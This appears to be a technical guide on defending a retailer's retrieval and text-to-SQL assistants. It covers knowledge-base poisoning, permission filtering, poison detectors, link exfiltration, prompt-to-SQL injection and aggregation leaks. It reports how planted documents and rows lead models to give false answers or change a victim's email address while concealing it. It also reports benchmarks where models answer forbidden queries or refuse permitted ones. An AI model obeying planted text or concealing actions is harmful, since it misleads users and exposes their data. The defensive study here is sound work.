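*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that a few planted documents can make a retrieval system give false answers. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then writes documents with two parts. One part resembles the question, so that the search ranks the document highly, and the other states the false answer as fact. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) report in *TRIS* that five such documents per question were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time, even when the model knew the right answer without retrieval. The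 attack failed when the search did not return the planted text, or when the language model that wrote the text had included the correct answer by mistake.

The success rate is not always 90%. In the tests by Munir and colleagues, the same kind of attack succeeded against 64–87% of questions when the application had no defence and retrieved 50 passages. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) planted one document among the ten retrieved and measured a success rate of 32–61%. Newer attacks are designed to work with only one document per question, so a retailer cannot assume an attacker needs five.

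### Checks on ingestion

Only 9 of the 43 publications behind the catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues are mainly about defence. Much of the defensive work acts only after a poisoned document is in the store, including all five defences that *DenialRAG* (2026) tests. The case for checking documents before they are stored therefore rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

Some checks on new documents are simple enough to be worth having. The ingestion software can compare the text that the model will receive with what a person sees on the page, because an attacker can hide text by changing its colour or size. It can scan each document for injected instructions with the same kind of detector that the chatbot uses on messages. It can also add the document to a test copy of the index and run a few hundred common questions against it. If a kettle data sheet ranks first for "can I get a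 refund?", a person should read the data sheet before it goes live.

False statements are harder to detect than instructions. One possible check uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, which can reveal garbled text. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applied a perplexity check to the planted passages from *PoisonedRAG*. The check had an AUC of 0.773, meaning that a random poisoned passage had higher perplexity than a random genuine one about 77% of the time. However, it missed every poisoned passage at the chosen threshold. To avoid false alarms, a threshold has to be higher than the scores of nearly all genuine passages, and fluent poisoned passages do not score that high.

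### Searching only what the user may read

Suppose shop workers can use the document search too, and somebody has copied a payroll file into a folder it indexes. A worker asks what store managers earn. Six of the ten best-matching passages come from the payroll file.

If the retailer relies on filtering the answer, the model reads the salaries first. The filter must then recognise every form in which the answer could reveal them. It may catch "£41,200", but if the worker asks whether Anna earns more than Ben, the answer "yes" contains no salary. A refusal can also reveal information. Harang describes a filter that blocks any mention of a secret project, so the refusal confirms that the project exists. By the time the filter checks the answer, the payroll text may also be in the model provider's logs.

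The retailer could instead discard forbidden passages after the search but before the model sees them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the easiest pattern to build and the weakest of the three it compares, since the search has already returned the payroll passages and a single filter must keep them from the model. Late filtering also worsens answers to legitimate questions. The answer to the worker's question now draws on four passages instead of ten, and permitted passages that ranked eleventh or lower are never included. If a share p of the top results is permitted, the search must fetch about k/p passages to leave k, which here is 10/0.4, or 25.

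Filtering the search by permission avoids both problems. The application takes the worker's role from the login system, never from the conversation, and searches only the passages that role may read. The worker gets the ten best permitted passages, perhaps including the staff handbook's pay bands, and the payroll text never leaves the store. This is role-based access control, which grants permission to read or change data according to the user's role.

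There are several ways to build it:

- **Metadata filtering** attaches permissions to every passage and checks them during the search. If the retailer reclassifies a document, it has to update every passage cut from it.
- **Separate indexes** keep restricted documents apart. They give strong isolation, but as *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out, an index for each role means storing a passage m times if m roles share it.
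- **Row-level security** makes the database itself withhold rows that the user may not read.
- **Policies built into the embeddings** transform the vectors so that a query matches only documents under the same policy. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes several such designs, which reduce the reliance on metadata during the search.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a test in which row-level security reduced leaks of data between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the test is weak evidence that row-level security works. The better argument for it is that the model can't leak a row the database never returns.

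A language model can also filter by role, but this is a weaker control. *ARBITER* (2025) gives a model a description of each role and has it classify messages, and adds the role to the search query to make suitable passages more likely to be retrieved. Adding the role can improve relevance, but it is not enough to protect confidential documents such as payroll records.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines metadata filtering with a second filter after retrieval, and puts the most restricted documents in a separate index. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also describes checking permission again before text enters the prompt. This design seems sensible for the retailer, though the payroll file probably should not be in any index the assistant can reach.

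None of this helps if the file's permissions are wrong. Harang found that people are bad at setting and maintaining permissions, and that retrieval is very good at finding the documents they leave exposed. He recommends removing messy sources until somebody has cleaned them up, and using the assistant itself to look for badly secured documents. Before launch, the retailer could log in as a shop worker and search for salaries, contracts and passwords.

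### Provenance labels

A provenance label records who submitted a passage, when they submitted it, who approved it and which version it is. The ingestion software must attach this label outside the text, because an attacker can write anything in the text itself. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* describes attacks that present the false answer as a correction confirmed by the latest data, or add dates and signs of authority. A genuine change to the returns policy would read much the same, but a label showing that the legal department submitted it can distinguish it from an attack.

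The search can then use the label to retrieve only the legal department's pages for questions about returns. The application can also show the source beside each answer, as Harang recommends, so that a customer or employee can check it. A label doesn't protect against a stolen legal department account or a lawyer who uploads the wrong draft.

### Detecting poisoned passages after retrieval

Three defences published in 2026 look for poison among the retrieved passages, each using a different signal.

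The first uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found that attention concentrated on the planted passages when a model generated a poisoned answer. Their detector, D-SCAN, adds up the attention each passage receives, divides by the passage's length and converts the results to shares. If passage k has share wₖ, the entropy

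H = −Σ wₖ log wₖ

measures how evenly the model spreads its attention. Five passages with equal shares give 1.61. One passage with 80% and four with 5% each give 0.78. A small classifier trained on this and related measures decides whether the answer is suspicious. Poisoned answers were also more confident than clean ones, so an alarm for low confidence would have missed them.

Like Anthropic's probe, D-SCAN needs access to the internals of the model that generates the answer. Its test questions required the model to combine several documents, so attention was naturally spread out when no passages were planted. A question about opened kettles may have only one relevant page, and a correct answer could trigger a false alarm. Half of the test set was poisoned, with two planted passages out of five, and Ren and colleagues did not test attackers who try to spread the model's attention. Somewhat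 reassuringly, *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) found with a related detector that removing the words that attracted attention made the attack harder to detect but also weaker.

TRIS places up to three filters between the search and the model:

1. A second embedding model sorts the passages into clusters, and the filter keeps the largest cluster.
2. A text comparison discards passages whose opening words closely match the question.
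3. A language model answers the question from its own knowledge, and the filter discards passages that clearly contradict that answer.

The text comparison accounted for most of the reported drop in attack success. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, it alone reduced attack success from 67% to 4%, because the test attack put the question at the start of each planted document. When attackers paraphrased the question, nearly all their documents still reached the top 50, and 32% of attacks succeeded against the first two filters. Adding the language model lowered the success rate to 15%.

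The retailer should expect less from that third filter. It lets a passage through when the model cannot answer the question from its training alone, as it did for all ten test questions about events after the model's training. A general-purpose model is unlikely to have learned one retailer's returns policy. The clustering also removes genuine passages. In the paraphrasing test it removed about 17 of 50 passages per question, of which only about 2.5 were poisoned, so nearly a third of the genuine passages were lost. Enough remained to answer from, but with only five passages to begin with, clustering became unreliable and 85–93% of attacks succeeded.

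RAGSentinel looks for agreement among passages. It uses a separate open model, the encoder, and needs no access to the inside of the model that answers. The encoder processes the question alone, giving an internal state h₀, and then the question with each passage i, giving hᵢ. The difference

δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀

represents the passage's effect. After limiting unusually large effects and subtracting the average, which removes what the passages share because they are on the same topic, the method has an adjusted effect zᵢ for each passage. It then finds the central point

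c = arg min Σ ‖x − zᵢ‖,

the point x with the smallest total distance to all of them. Passages whose effects point away from c, or from their nearest neighbours, are outliers. One extreme passage can drag an average far away, but c stays near the genuine passages as long as they are in the majority.

In the main test, one passage in ten was poisoned, and the average attack success rate was 6%. With two, three and four poisoned passages, it rose to 12%, 22% and 36%. An attacker who planted five documents, as in *PoisonedRAG*, could supply half the passages and break the method's central assumption. Relying on agreement between passages can also favour outdated information. If nine old pages give a 30-day returns period and one new page gives 14 days, the correct page is the outlier.

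Quan and colleagues tested attackers who knew the defence method. These attackers wrote 50 candidate documents per question and used the defence's default encoder to pick the one most likely to pass. They did not optimise the text against the defender's own encoder, and such attacks remain an open problem.

| | D-SCAN | TRIS | RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Ren and colleagues | Munir and colleagues | Quan and colleagues |
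| Signal | Attention concentrated on a few passages | Unusual cluster, opening that repeats the question, contradiction with the model's knowledge | Disagreement with the majority of passages |
| Access needed | Attention weights of the answering model | Question and passages, plus an LLM for the third filter | Question and passages, plus a separate encoder |
| Poison in main test | 2 of 5 passages | 5 documents planted, 50 retrieved | 1 of 10 passages |
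| Detection | AUC 0.83–0.93 with ten answers per question, 0.80–0.88 with one | Attack success cut from 64–87% to 3–14% with two filters | Attack success 3–11%; 5–10% of poisoned passages missed |
| False alarms | No rate reported | Nearly a third of genuine passages removed in one test (calculated) | 1–6% of genuine passages flagged |
| Added time per question | Not measured | About 12 ms; 16–19 s more with the third filter | About 0.5 s |
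| Attackers who knew the defence | Not tested | 32% success, or 15% with the third filter, on Natural Questions; stronger attackers not tested | 3–11% success |

RAGSentinel's seemingly low false-alarm rate does not count all the genuine passages it discards. The filter passes at most half of the retrieved passages to the model, so if nine of ten are genuine, it discards at least four of those. When there was no attack, accuracy fell by up to 5 percentage points with one model and by 7–15 with another. At the retailer, 25,000 questions a day with ten passages each would also produce 2,500–15,000 wrongly flagged passages. Software can drop these automatically, but there would be too many for staff to investigate.

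*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) found that some defences caused the attacker's target answer to appear where it had not appeared before. The study compares answers to the same questions with and without poisoned documents, and with and without the defence. The retailer should run all four combinations on its own documents before choosing a filter, especially since these studies mostly tested defences on small or old models such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo.

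### When the model notices the contradiction

A simpler defence is to tell the model to watch for conflicting documents. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this by instructing a model to ignore suspicious information and prefer "I don't know" when sources disagreed. The model's written reasoning mentioned contradictions, but its answers still endorsed the planted claim for 24% of questions, compared with 34% without the instruction. A separate step that first classified the documents as dangerous or safe reduced the rate to 10%.

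The finding is plausible, but Yu and colleagues also report that the model answered "I don't know" to 82% of poisoned questions. Added to the 24%, that makes 106%, so either some answers were counted in both rates or the rates come from different sets.

Their alternative is to keep untrusted text away from the model that writes the answer. In Cordon-MAS, one model reads the documents and converts them into short factual claims. An auditor compares the claims, a gate decides whether the surviving ones can answer the question, and a final model writes the answer from those claims alone. The auditor gives each claim a risk score

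R = I × (1 − S),

where I is the claim's influence on the answer and S is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. It rejects scores above 0.65. A claim with influence 0.9 and support 0.2 scores 0.72 and fails, while the same claim with support 0.5 scores 0.45 and passes.

Across five datasets, attack success fell from 27.5% to 2.1%. Isolation alone seems to do little against false facts, because the first model turns a false sentence into a tidy false claim, and something still has to detect that it is false. In an ablation, where the researchers removed one component at a time, attack success was 41% without the auditor, higher than for the undefended system in the main test. The two tests are not fully comparable, since attack success against the complete system was 6% in the ablation and 2.1% in the main test.

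Isolation should protect better against injected instructions than against false claims, because the final model never reads the original text that contains the instructions. This is an inference, since the tests did not include injected instructions.

When there was no poison, Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions, took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much. It answered about 49% of all questions correctly, against 53% for the undefended system, but wrong answers fell from 47% to about 11%. That trade-off is worthwhile for a question about a product recall, but for a system that receives 25,000 everyday questions a day, it could mean 10,000 refusals.

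Cordon-MAS is weak against planted documents that support one another, which got past its auditor 70.3% of the time. On one dataset of scientific claims, attack success ranged from 2.0% to 26.5% depending on the sample. Yu and colleagues conclude that agreement among stored documents is not enough and that the auditor needs outside evidence, such as provenance. If documents were reliably labelled by origin, the auditor could count five data sheets from one supplier as one source. For the retailer's returns questions, answering only from the legal department's pages would probably achieve more than Cordon-MAS and cost much less.

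### The answer and its outgoing links

Before displaying an answer, the application can check whether the retrieved passages support it. This catches policies that the model invents, but not false answers supported by a planted passage. Permission to retrieve a text does not always include permission to reproduce all of it. *Protection Is Not One Event* gives the example of subscribers who may search licensed books, while the operator must stop the model from reproducing whole chapters. The retailer may have the same problem with suppliers' manuals.

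Links and images need a separate check because their addresses can contain data, which the browser sends out when it requests them, as in OWASP's scenario of the summarised web page. The user has to click a link for this to happen, but the browser may load an image as soon as the answer appears, as in EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Harang describes a demonstration in which the injected text also got past a filter meant to remove malicious links. Permitting only known addresses is therefore safer than trying to recognise bad ones. He recommends that applications load active content only when the user acts, or at least only from safe sites, and that they never hide a link's real destination behind its text.

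The retailer could go further by not letting the model write web addresses. The model would return a document's identifier, and ordinary code would look up the matching page on the retailer's website. The application would remove every other link and image before any part of the answer reached the browser. A permitted site can still be a risk if it forwards requests elsewhere, so the list of permitted sites should name specific pages or servers where possible.

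### Signals to watch in live traffic

A new document that ranks highly for many unrelated questions is worth checking. The retailer can count how many questions each document is retrieved for in a day and compare that count with the counts for other new documents of the same type. If a new data sheet normally appears for 20 questions on its first day and one appears for 900, staff can remove it from the index while they read it. A product launch could cause the same jump, so a high count doesn't prove an attack.

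This signal will miss an attacker who targets a single question, as in *PoisonedRAG*. The retailer should also watch for a sudden change in the top sources for its most common and most sensitive questions, particularly when several new documents from the same submitter replace an established page.

An answer that rests on a single recent source is another warning sign, especially if older passages disagree with it. Attention weights would show this reliance directly, but an application without access to them can ask the model to cite its sources, or remove the new passage and see whether the answer changes. Many of these cases will be genuine updates, and staff can use the provenance label to sort them quickly. For example, a new returns period needs investigation if it comes from a supplier's file, but not if it comes from the legal department.

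Retrieval across permission boundaries is the easiest signal to interpret because it should never happen. If the search filters by permission and a second check follows, the second check should have nothing to remove. Each passage it removes is evidence that the first filter failed, even though the user saw nothing. Both checks will miss a document with the wrong permission label, so the retailer can also plant a canary, a unique invented record, in the payroll file. If the canary appears in a shop worker's search results, the file is exposed, regardless of its label.

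## Checking each database query before it runs

Permissions matter even more for the retailer's database tool than for its document search, because the model writes the command that reads or changes the data.

### How a plain request becomes a harmful query

An employee who types "remove the test customers" has not written any SQL, but the model could turn the request into this:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers WHERE name ILIKE '%test%';
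```

This command would also delete a customer called Testa. A filter that searches employees' messages for SQL would find nothing, because the command first appears in the model's output. An attacker can deliberately write a message that leads the model to produce a harmful command in the same way. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025) named this prompt-to-SQL injection.

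Their study, which first appeared in 2023, tested the job-listings chatbot that had full access to its database. The chatbot ran on LangChain, a software library that connects language models to databases and other tools. The team ran seven attacks against GPT-3.5, 30 times each. With no restrictions in the prompt, simple requests to read, change or delete data worked every time.

The team then added a rule to the prompt that the model should only read data. A direct order to ignore the rule failed, but a longer message containing a made-up record of the model already complying worked in every attempt. The team also gave the model the user's ID and told it not to show other people's records. When the attacker, as user 1, asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query that required the ID to be both 1 and 2, which returned nothing. The attacker then claimed to be user 2, and the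 model dropped the restriction.

Both kinds of bypass also worked on the six other models the team tried, although GPT-4 needed more elaborate messages. Newer models may well resist these particular messages, but Pedro and colleagues know of no way to write a prompt that is provably secure against every input.

### Instructions stored in a row

The same study tested the planted job listing that made a chatbot claim there were no jobs. The attack worked every time on a chatbot limited to one query per question, and 60% of the time on an agent that could run several. When it failed, the agent either left out the planted listing or showed it among the others.

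In a worse attack on the agent, the attacker put instructions in a job description and waited for somebody to ask about the listings. The agent read the description, changed a victim's email address to the attacker's, and then answered the original question without mentioning the planted listing. The attacker could then take over the victim's account. With PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the agent changed the address but then revealed the attack in its answer or kept repeating the change. The team could not reproduce this attack on GPT-4.

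At the retailer, a customer's delivery note could have the same effect if the database tool can run several queries and its account can change data. If the account can only read data, the note could still cause a false answer.

Some tools also show stored text to the model before anyone asks about it. *SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) describes a service that fetches sample rows from each table, has a model describe the tables, and reuses the description for the rest of the session. A planted note in those samples could influence later queries on unrelated subjects. The retailer could avoid this by leaving free-text columns out of the samples.

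### Four defences and their cost

Pedro and colleagues built four defences and tested them on a bookshop application with about 212,000 books and 2 million reviews. The attacker planted instructions in a product review.

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Added time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database account that can only read | Deleting or changing data, including on a planted instruction | Negligible | The account can still read other people's data |
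| Rewriting each query so that it covers only the user's own rows | Reading other users' data | 1.87 ms | The rewriting code must find every table in the query |
| Putting the user's own data in the prompt in advance | Reading other users' data | 0.7 ms | Large amounts of data do not fit or cost too much |
| A second model that checks returned rows for instructions | Planted instructions | 0.35–0.51 s | An attacker may be able to trick the second model too |

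Together the defences stopped all seven attacks. This is a weak test of how they would handle new attacks, because the team designed the defences with those seven in mind and put examples of possible attacks in the second model's prompt.

Loading data in advance would suit a customer who asks about her own parcel, since the application can fetch that one order. It wouldn't work for an analyst who might ask about any of the retailer's orders, so the retailer needs to control the analyst's queries.

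### The account and the connection

The database enforces its permissions no matter what SQL the model writes. A check in the application is weaker because it works only if the code interprets the query the same way the database does. A rule in the prompt only makes the model more likely to write a suitable query.

Two queries show how these controls fit together. All the details and limits are illustrative. An analyst for the North region may read her region's orders but not customers' contact details. She asks how many September orders arrived late from each warehouse, and the model writes:

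```sql
SELECT warehouse, COUNT(*) AS late_orders
FROM orders
WHERE delivered_late
  AND order_date >= '2026-09-01'
  AND order_date < '2026-10-01'
GROUP BY warehouse;
```

She then asks for "everything we have on customers with late orders":

```sql
SELECT *
FROM customers
JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
WHERE orders.delivered_late;
```

The second request may be innocent, since she might want to know which customers to apologise to. But the query would also return their addresses and everything else in both tables.

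The application should connect through a database account that has no more rights than the analyst, and it should take her role from the login system. Her account can read every column of the orders table, but only the customer number and region in the customers table. The database allows the first query but refuses the second, because its asterisk requests every column. To see what the other checks add, suppose somebody has mistakenly given her account access to the whole customers table.

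The connection should also be read-only. Ijaz's service sets this in the driver, the software the application uses to communicate with the database, so the setting covers every query. The analyst's two queries only read data, so both pass. The account should also lack write permission, because a command may be able to make a read-only session writable again. Neither measure protects confidentiality, because the second query could copy every address without changing anything.

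### Parsing the query and checking its contents

Next, a parser converts the SQL into a syntax tree, which separates the query into its operation, tables, columns and conditions. The application should reject any query it cannot parse. It can parse both of these queries.

Searching the SQL as plain text is less reliable. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), whose paper *DRL* describes a layer of checks between a model and a database, report a mistake in their own test software. A text pattern meant to remove unwanted prefixes from table names also removed the labels showing which table a column belonged to. This made correct queries ambiguous, and only 56–60% of a sample ran. After the fix, 93–98% ran. A similar bug in a security check could let an unsafe query through.

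The syntax tree also shows how many statements there are. Allowing only one prevents a harmful command from following a harmless query, and both of the analyst's queries pass this check. Checking only a statement's first word can't confirm that it just reads data. DRL accepts statements that begin with `SELECT` or `WITH`, but in the PostgreSQL database, a statement that begins with `WITH` can contain a deletion. The application should search the whole tree for operations that change data.

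It then compares the query with a list of the tables, columns and functions that the role may use. Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, write the rule for tables and columns as

Perm(Y) ⊆ Πᵣ,

where Perm(Y) is every combination of table, column and operation that query Y needs, and Πᵣ is the set that role r may use. The first query reads the warehouse, the late-delivery flag and the order date, all of which are permitted. For the second, the application first has to replace the asterisk with the actual column names. It then finds names, email addresses and postal addresses and rejects the query, despite the mistake in the account's permissions.

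The check also covers columns used only in conditions, because a query that counts customers at a particular address can confirm that someone lives there without displaying the address. The list of functions matters because some functions can read files or change data from within a `SELECT`. The first query uses only `COUNT`, which is permitted, and the second uses no functions.

The retailer can also leave delivery notes off the list for analysts who need only totals. This would block the most obvious route for planted instructions.

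### Limiting the rows

The first query still covers every region. The application can restrict it by replacing the table with a smaller one, using the rewriting method that Pedro and colleagues tested:

```sql
SELECT warehouse, COUNT(*) AS late_orders
FROM (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE region = 'North') AS orders
WHERE delivered_late
  AND order_date >= '2026-09-01'
  AND order_date < '2026-10-01'
GROUP BY warehouse;
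```

The database first selects the North region's orders and then counts the late ones. The value "North" must come from the login system, not from the question or the model. The same filter on both tables would limit the second query to North customers but wouldn't reject it, so the query would still return their addresses.

Row-level security, which the document search can also use, applies the filter inside the database. This is safer than having the application rewrite the query, because the application's code might miss a table inside a nested query. With either method, the answer should include a note that it covers only the North region, so that the analyst doesn't mistake it for the national total.

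### Estimating the cost and setting limits

Before running a query, the application can request the query's execution plan, which shows how the database would find the data and roughly how much work that would take. For the first query, the database might estimate that it will read 40,000 rows. The second query has no date range, so the estimate might be 2 million. A limit of 500,000 rows would allow the first query and block the second.

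A fixed ban on certain query plans can block too much, and a limit on estimated work is easier to adjust. DRL flags any query that reads a busy table from beginning to end, then rewrites or rejects it. In tests on PostgreSQL, only 68.6% of the reference queries, which were supposed to be correct answers, met this rule. After an automatic rewrite, 70.8% of a slightly smaller set met it. If the retailer rejected every query that failed the rule, it could block about three in ten legitimate ones.

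Correct queries can still be slow. In the same tests, one query returned the right rows but recalculated an average for each one and took about 5 seconds, while 95% of that model's queries finished within 23 milliseconds. The application also has to inspect the whole plan. An early version of the DRL software checked only the top level and missed full-table reads inside subqueries.

Because estimates can be wrong, the database should cancel any query that runs for longer than, say, 5 seconds, and the application should accept no more than 1,000 rows. The first query finishes quickly and returns one row per warehouse. If the second query got this far, it might hit the time limit, or it might return the details of 1,000 customers before the application cut it off, so a row limit reduces a leak but does not prevent it. The application should also label incomplete results before passing them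 to the model. Otherwise, the model's answer might give 1,000 as the total number of customers with late orders.

### Checking the rows and handling failures

The last check examines the returned rows before the model receives them. The first result contains only warehouse names and counts, so it passes. The second contains email addresses that the analyst is not allowed to see, so the application withholds it and reports the error in the account's permissions. The application can also search free text for instructions, using a second model or a detector like those used on chatbot messages. The detector would probably be faster.

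Some tools use the model to repair a query that fails. Ijaz gives the model the database's error message and runs the corrected query, repeating this if necessary. On 75 test questions, this raised the best model's accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, to 57.3%. The repair loop also treats an empty result as a failure. If the result is empty because the user isn't allowed to see the rows, the model may try another way to get them.

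The repair loop should therefore stop when a query is refused for lack of permission. Every rewritten query must go through all the checks again, and the retailer should limit the number of attempts (DRL allows two). The application should also keep raw database errors out of the answer, because they can reveal column names. In one of Ijaz's examples, the error message for a wrong column name suggests a real one.

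### What each check should log

Every log entry should record the user, the role, the question, the model's SQL and the SQL the database ran. Each check then adds its own events to the log.

| Check | Enforced by | Events to log |
|---|---|---|
| Account permissions | Database | Every permission error and the table or column involved |
| Read-only connection | Database | Every attempt to change data |
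| Parsing | Application | Queries that the parser cannot read |
| One statement | Application | The number and type of statements in a rejected query |
| Tables, columns and functions | Application | Each item that is not permitted, and the version of the list |
| Row filter | Database, or application if it rewrites the query | The filter's value, and any query that lacks a required filter |
| Cost estimate | Application, using the database's estimate | The estimate, the limit, the decision and the actual running time |
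| Time and row limits | Database for time, application for rows | Cancelled queries and incomplete results |
| Returned rows | Application, sometimes with a model | The type of problem and the record's identifier, without the sensitive text |

A permission error from the database deserves particular attention because the application should already have rejected the query. Even though no data leaked, the error shows a gap in the application's checks. If a user only asked for information and the model then tries to change data, a planted instruction may be the cause. To find its source, staff need the identifiers of the rows that the model read earlier in the session.

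### Can a model enforce permissions itself?

Listing each role's permissions in the prompt and relying on the model to refuse forbidden requests would be simpler than checking each query. Fei and colleagues tested this approach on 13 models, using 3,160 questions about 53 databases from the existing benchmarks Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench. They used a language model to generate plausible roles and permissions for each database. Four people with database expertise reviewed each set, which needed three votes to pass. Pairing the questions with the roles produced 21,502 test cases.

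Each model received the question, the database schema and the role's permissions, and had to write a query or refuse. A program worked out the right decision by comparing the permissions needed for the reference query with those of the role. The two main metrics are

safe execution accuracy = C / N₊ and violation rate = V / N.

N is the number of requests, and N₊ is the number of permitted requests. C is the number of permitted requests that the model answered with a correct query that stayed within the role's permissions. V is the number of cases where the model answered a forbidden request or used data the role may not access. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

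| Model | Violations: Spider | Violations: BIRD | Violations: LiveSQLBench | Safe accuracy: Spider | Safe accuracy: BIRD | Safe accuracy: LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 17.8 | 67.6 | 59.3 | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 80.5 | 64.7 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1 | 8.8 | 26.8 | 75.6 | 56.7 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 21.2 | 35.3 | 80.3 | 66.6 | 16.2 |
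| Snowflake Arctic-R1-7B | 48.7 | 65.1 | 82.0 | 76.3 | 61.2 | 10.9 |

The Snowflake model specialises in writing SQL and had good accuracy on Spider and BIRD, but it almost never refused a request. Its violation rates therefore nearly matched the share of requests it should have refused, which was 47% on Spider and 65% on BIRD. The best models did much better, and GPT-5 wrongly refused permitted requests in only 0.7–4.5% of all cases. But every model had some violations on every benchmark, and violations became more common as queries combined more tables.

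Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest violation rate on BIRD, at 7.7%. Since 65% of the requests were forbidden, it answered at most about 12% of the forbidden ones. If the retailer's staff made 200 forbidden requests a day, a model with that rate could answer up to 24 of them.

Not every violation would leak data. About 65% of GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD used only permitted columns. In those cases, the model should have refused but instead wrote a query that answered a different question, which could mislead an analyst but wouldn't reveal anything confidential. The model tried to read a real forbidden column in about 4.5% of all cases. The benchmark uses ordinary questions, though, and someone trying to trick the model would probably succeed more often. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

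Hiding the forbidden tables and columns from the model reduced violations for DeepSeek's non-reasoning version from 49.9% to 40.1%, but raised them for GPT-5-mini from 12.7% to 26.8%. GPT-5-mini correctly guessed the names of forbidden columns about twice as often as it had used those columns when they were visible. It also more often wrote a query from the remaining columns when it should have refused.

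Further training mostly replaced violations with wrongful refusals. It cut the violation rate of one model, Llama3-SQLCoder-8B, from about 50% to 6% on Spider, but the model then wrongly refused permitted requests in 20% of all cases, and its safe accuracy fell from 61% to 45%. Wrongful refusals were also a problem in a small test of row restrictions like the analyst's regional limit, where GPT-5 had violations in 2.2% of cases and wrongly refused 9.2%.

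The retailer should therefore tell the model about permissions to make it more helpful, but shouldn't depend on it to enforce them. A model can explain why it cannot list customers' addresses and offer a count by region instead, whereas a database would just return an error. Fei and colleagues also recommend leaving enforcement to the database.

### The time the checks take, and what they cannot stop

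These checks add little delay. Mishra and colleagues tested DRL on 1,000 questions about databases with 465 tables in total. On PostgreSQL, 95% of requests spent no more than 3.9 to 4.6 milliseconds in the layer, depending on which parts were active and not counting the model's own time. On MySQL, the figure was 7.1 to 8.2 milliseconds.

The measurements come from single runs with the database on the same machine and exclude the syntax-tree validator, which the team ran separately. The retailer's full sequence would take longer. But the bookshop chatbot took 1.6–5.2 seconds to answer a question without the second model's check, so a few extra milliseconds are not a good reason to skip the checks.

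DRL also selects up to five relevant tables to show the model, which shortens the prompt. Mishra and colleagues warn against treating this as access control, because the database account may still be able to read the other tables.

They also state that DRL does not stop a well-formed query for data the account is authorised to read, even if the person asking has bad intentions. If a thief logs in with the head of sales's password and asks for customers' addresses, the query may pass every check in this sequence. Checks on individual queries also cannot reliably stop someone from piecing together confidential data from several permitted answers, or overloading the database with many small requests.

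## Leaks, false data and runaway cost across a text-to-SQL session

Answers from the database tool that are harmless separately can leak private data when combined. Suppose an analyst in the retailer's personnel department is allowed to see average salaries but not individual ones. She asks for the average salary in a team of ten and gets £62,000. She then asks for the average without the team's manager and gets £60,000. The ten salaries total £620,000 and the nine without the manager's total £540,000, so the manager earns £80,000.

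In general, if n people have an average salary of A, and n − 1 of them have an average of B, the remaining person earns

x = nA − (n − 1)B.

Both queries read permitted columns and return only an average, so they pass every check on single queries. In *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage, a disclosure that appears only when somebody combines two or more answers. It can also happen by accident. If the analyst runs the same query on Monday and Friday and one person leaves the team in between, the two averages reveal that person's salary.

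The structure of a database can leak in a similar way. *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes an attack that reconstructs a hidden schema from the SQL a model writes in reply to a series of questions. Defensive instructions in the prompt did not fully prevent the attack. The retailer can make it harder by not showing the SQL to users who don't need it.

### Limits on groups, overlaps and queries

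A minimum group size blocks any result that covers fewer than, say, four people. This stops a request for the average salary of one manager, but not the two queries above, which cover ten and nine people. It also blocks legitimate requests, such as when the head of a three-person shop wants to see averages for her own team.

An overlap limit rejects a query if the group of people behind its result differs from an earlier query's group by fewer than four people. This would block the analyst's second query. The application has to store the identifiers of the records behind each answer, because the same SQL can cover different people on different days. The limit would also block a legitimate request for an updated average after one person leaves.

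Three queries can get around both limits. The analyst could ask for the average salary of all ten people (£62,000), of five of them (£58,000) and of four others (£62,500). Each group has at least four members, and any two groups differ by at least five people. But the ten earn £620,000 in total, the five earn £290,000 and the four earn £250,000, which again leaves £80,000 for the manager.

A more thorough check treats each average as an equation and rejects a query if the equations together would determine one person's salary. It would catch this case, but it takes more computation and cannot account for what the analyst already knows, such as her own salary if she is in the team.

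A query budget limits how many questions a user may ask about a sensitive table. Two queries were enough to reveal the manager's salary, so a budget small enough to prevent that would make the tool almost useless. Budgets work better against someone who asks about one employee after another. Two colleagues can still pool their answers, so the retailer should also compare the query histories of people who work together.

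### Adding noise to the answers

Differential privacy adds random noise so that no answer depends much on any one record. Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026), in *PIMENTO*, give the standard definition. Let I and I′ be two databases that differ in one record. A mechanism M, which turns a database into a noisy answer, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers O,

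Pr[M(I) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(I′) ∈ O] + δ.

With a small ε, the answers are almost equally likely with or without the record. The term δ allows a small probability of exceptions. A common method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the answer.

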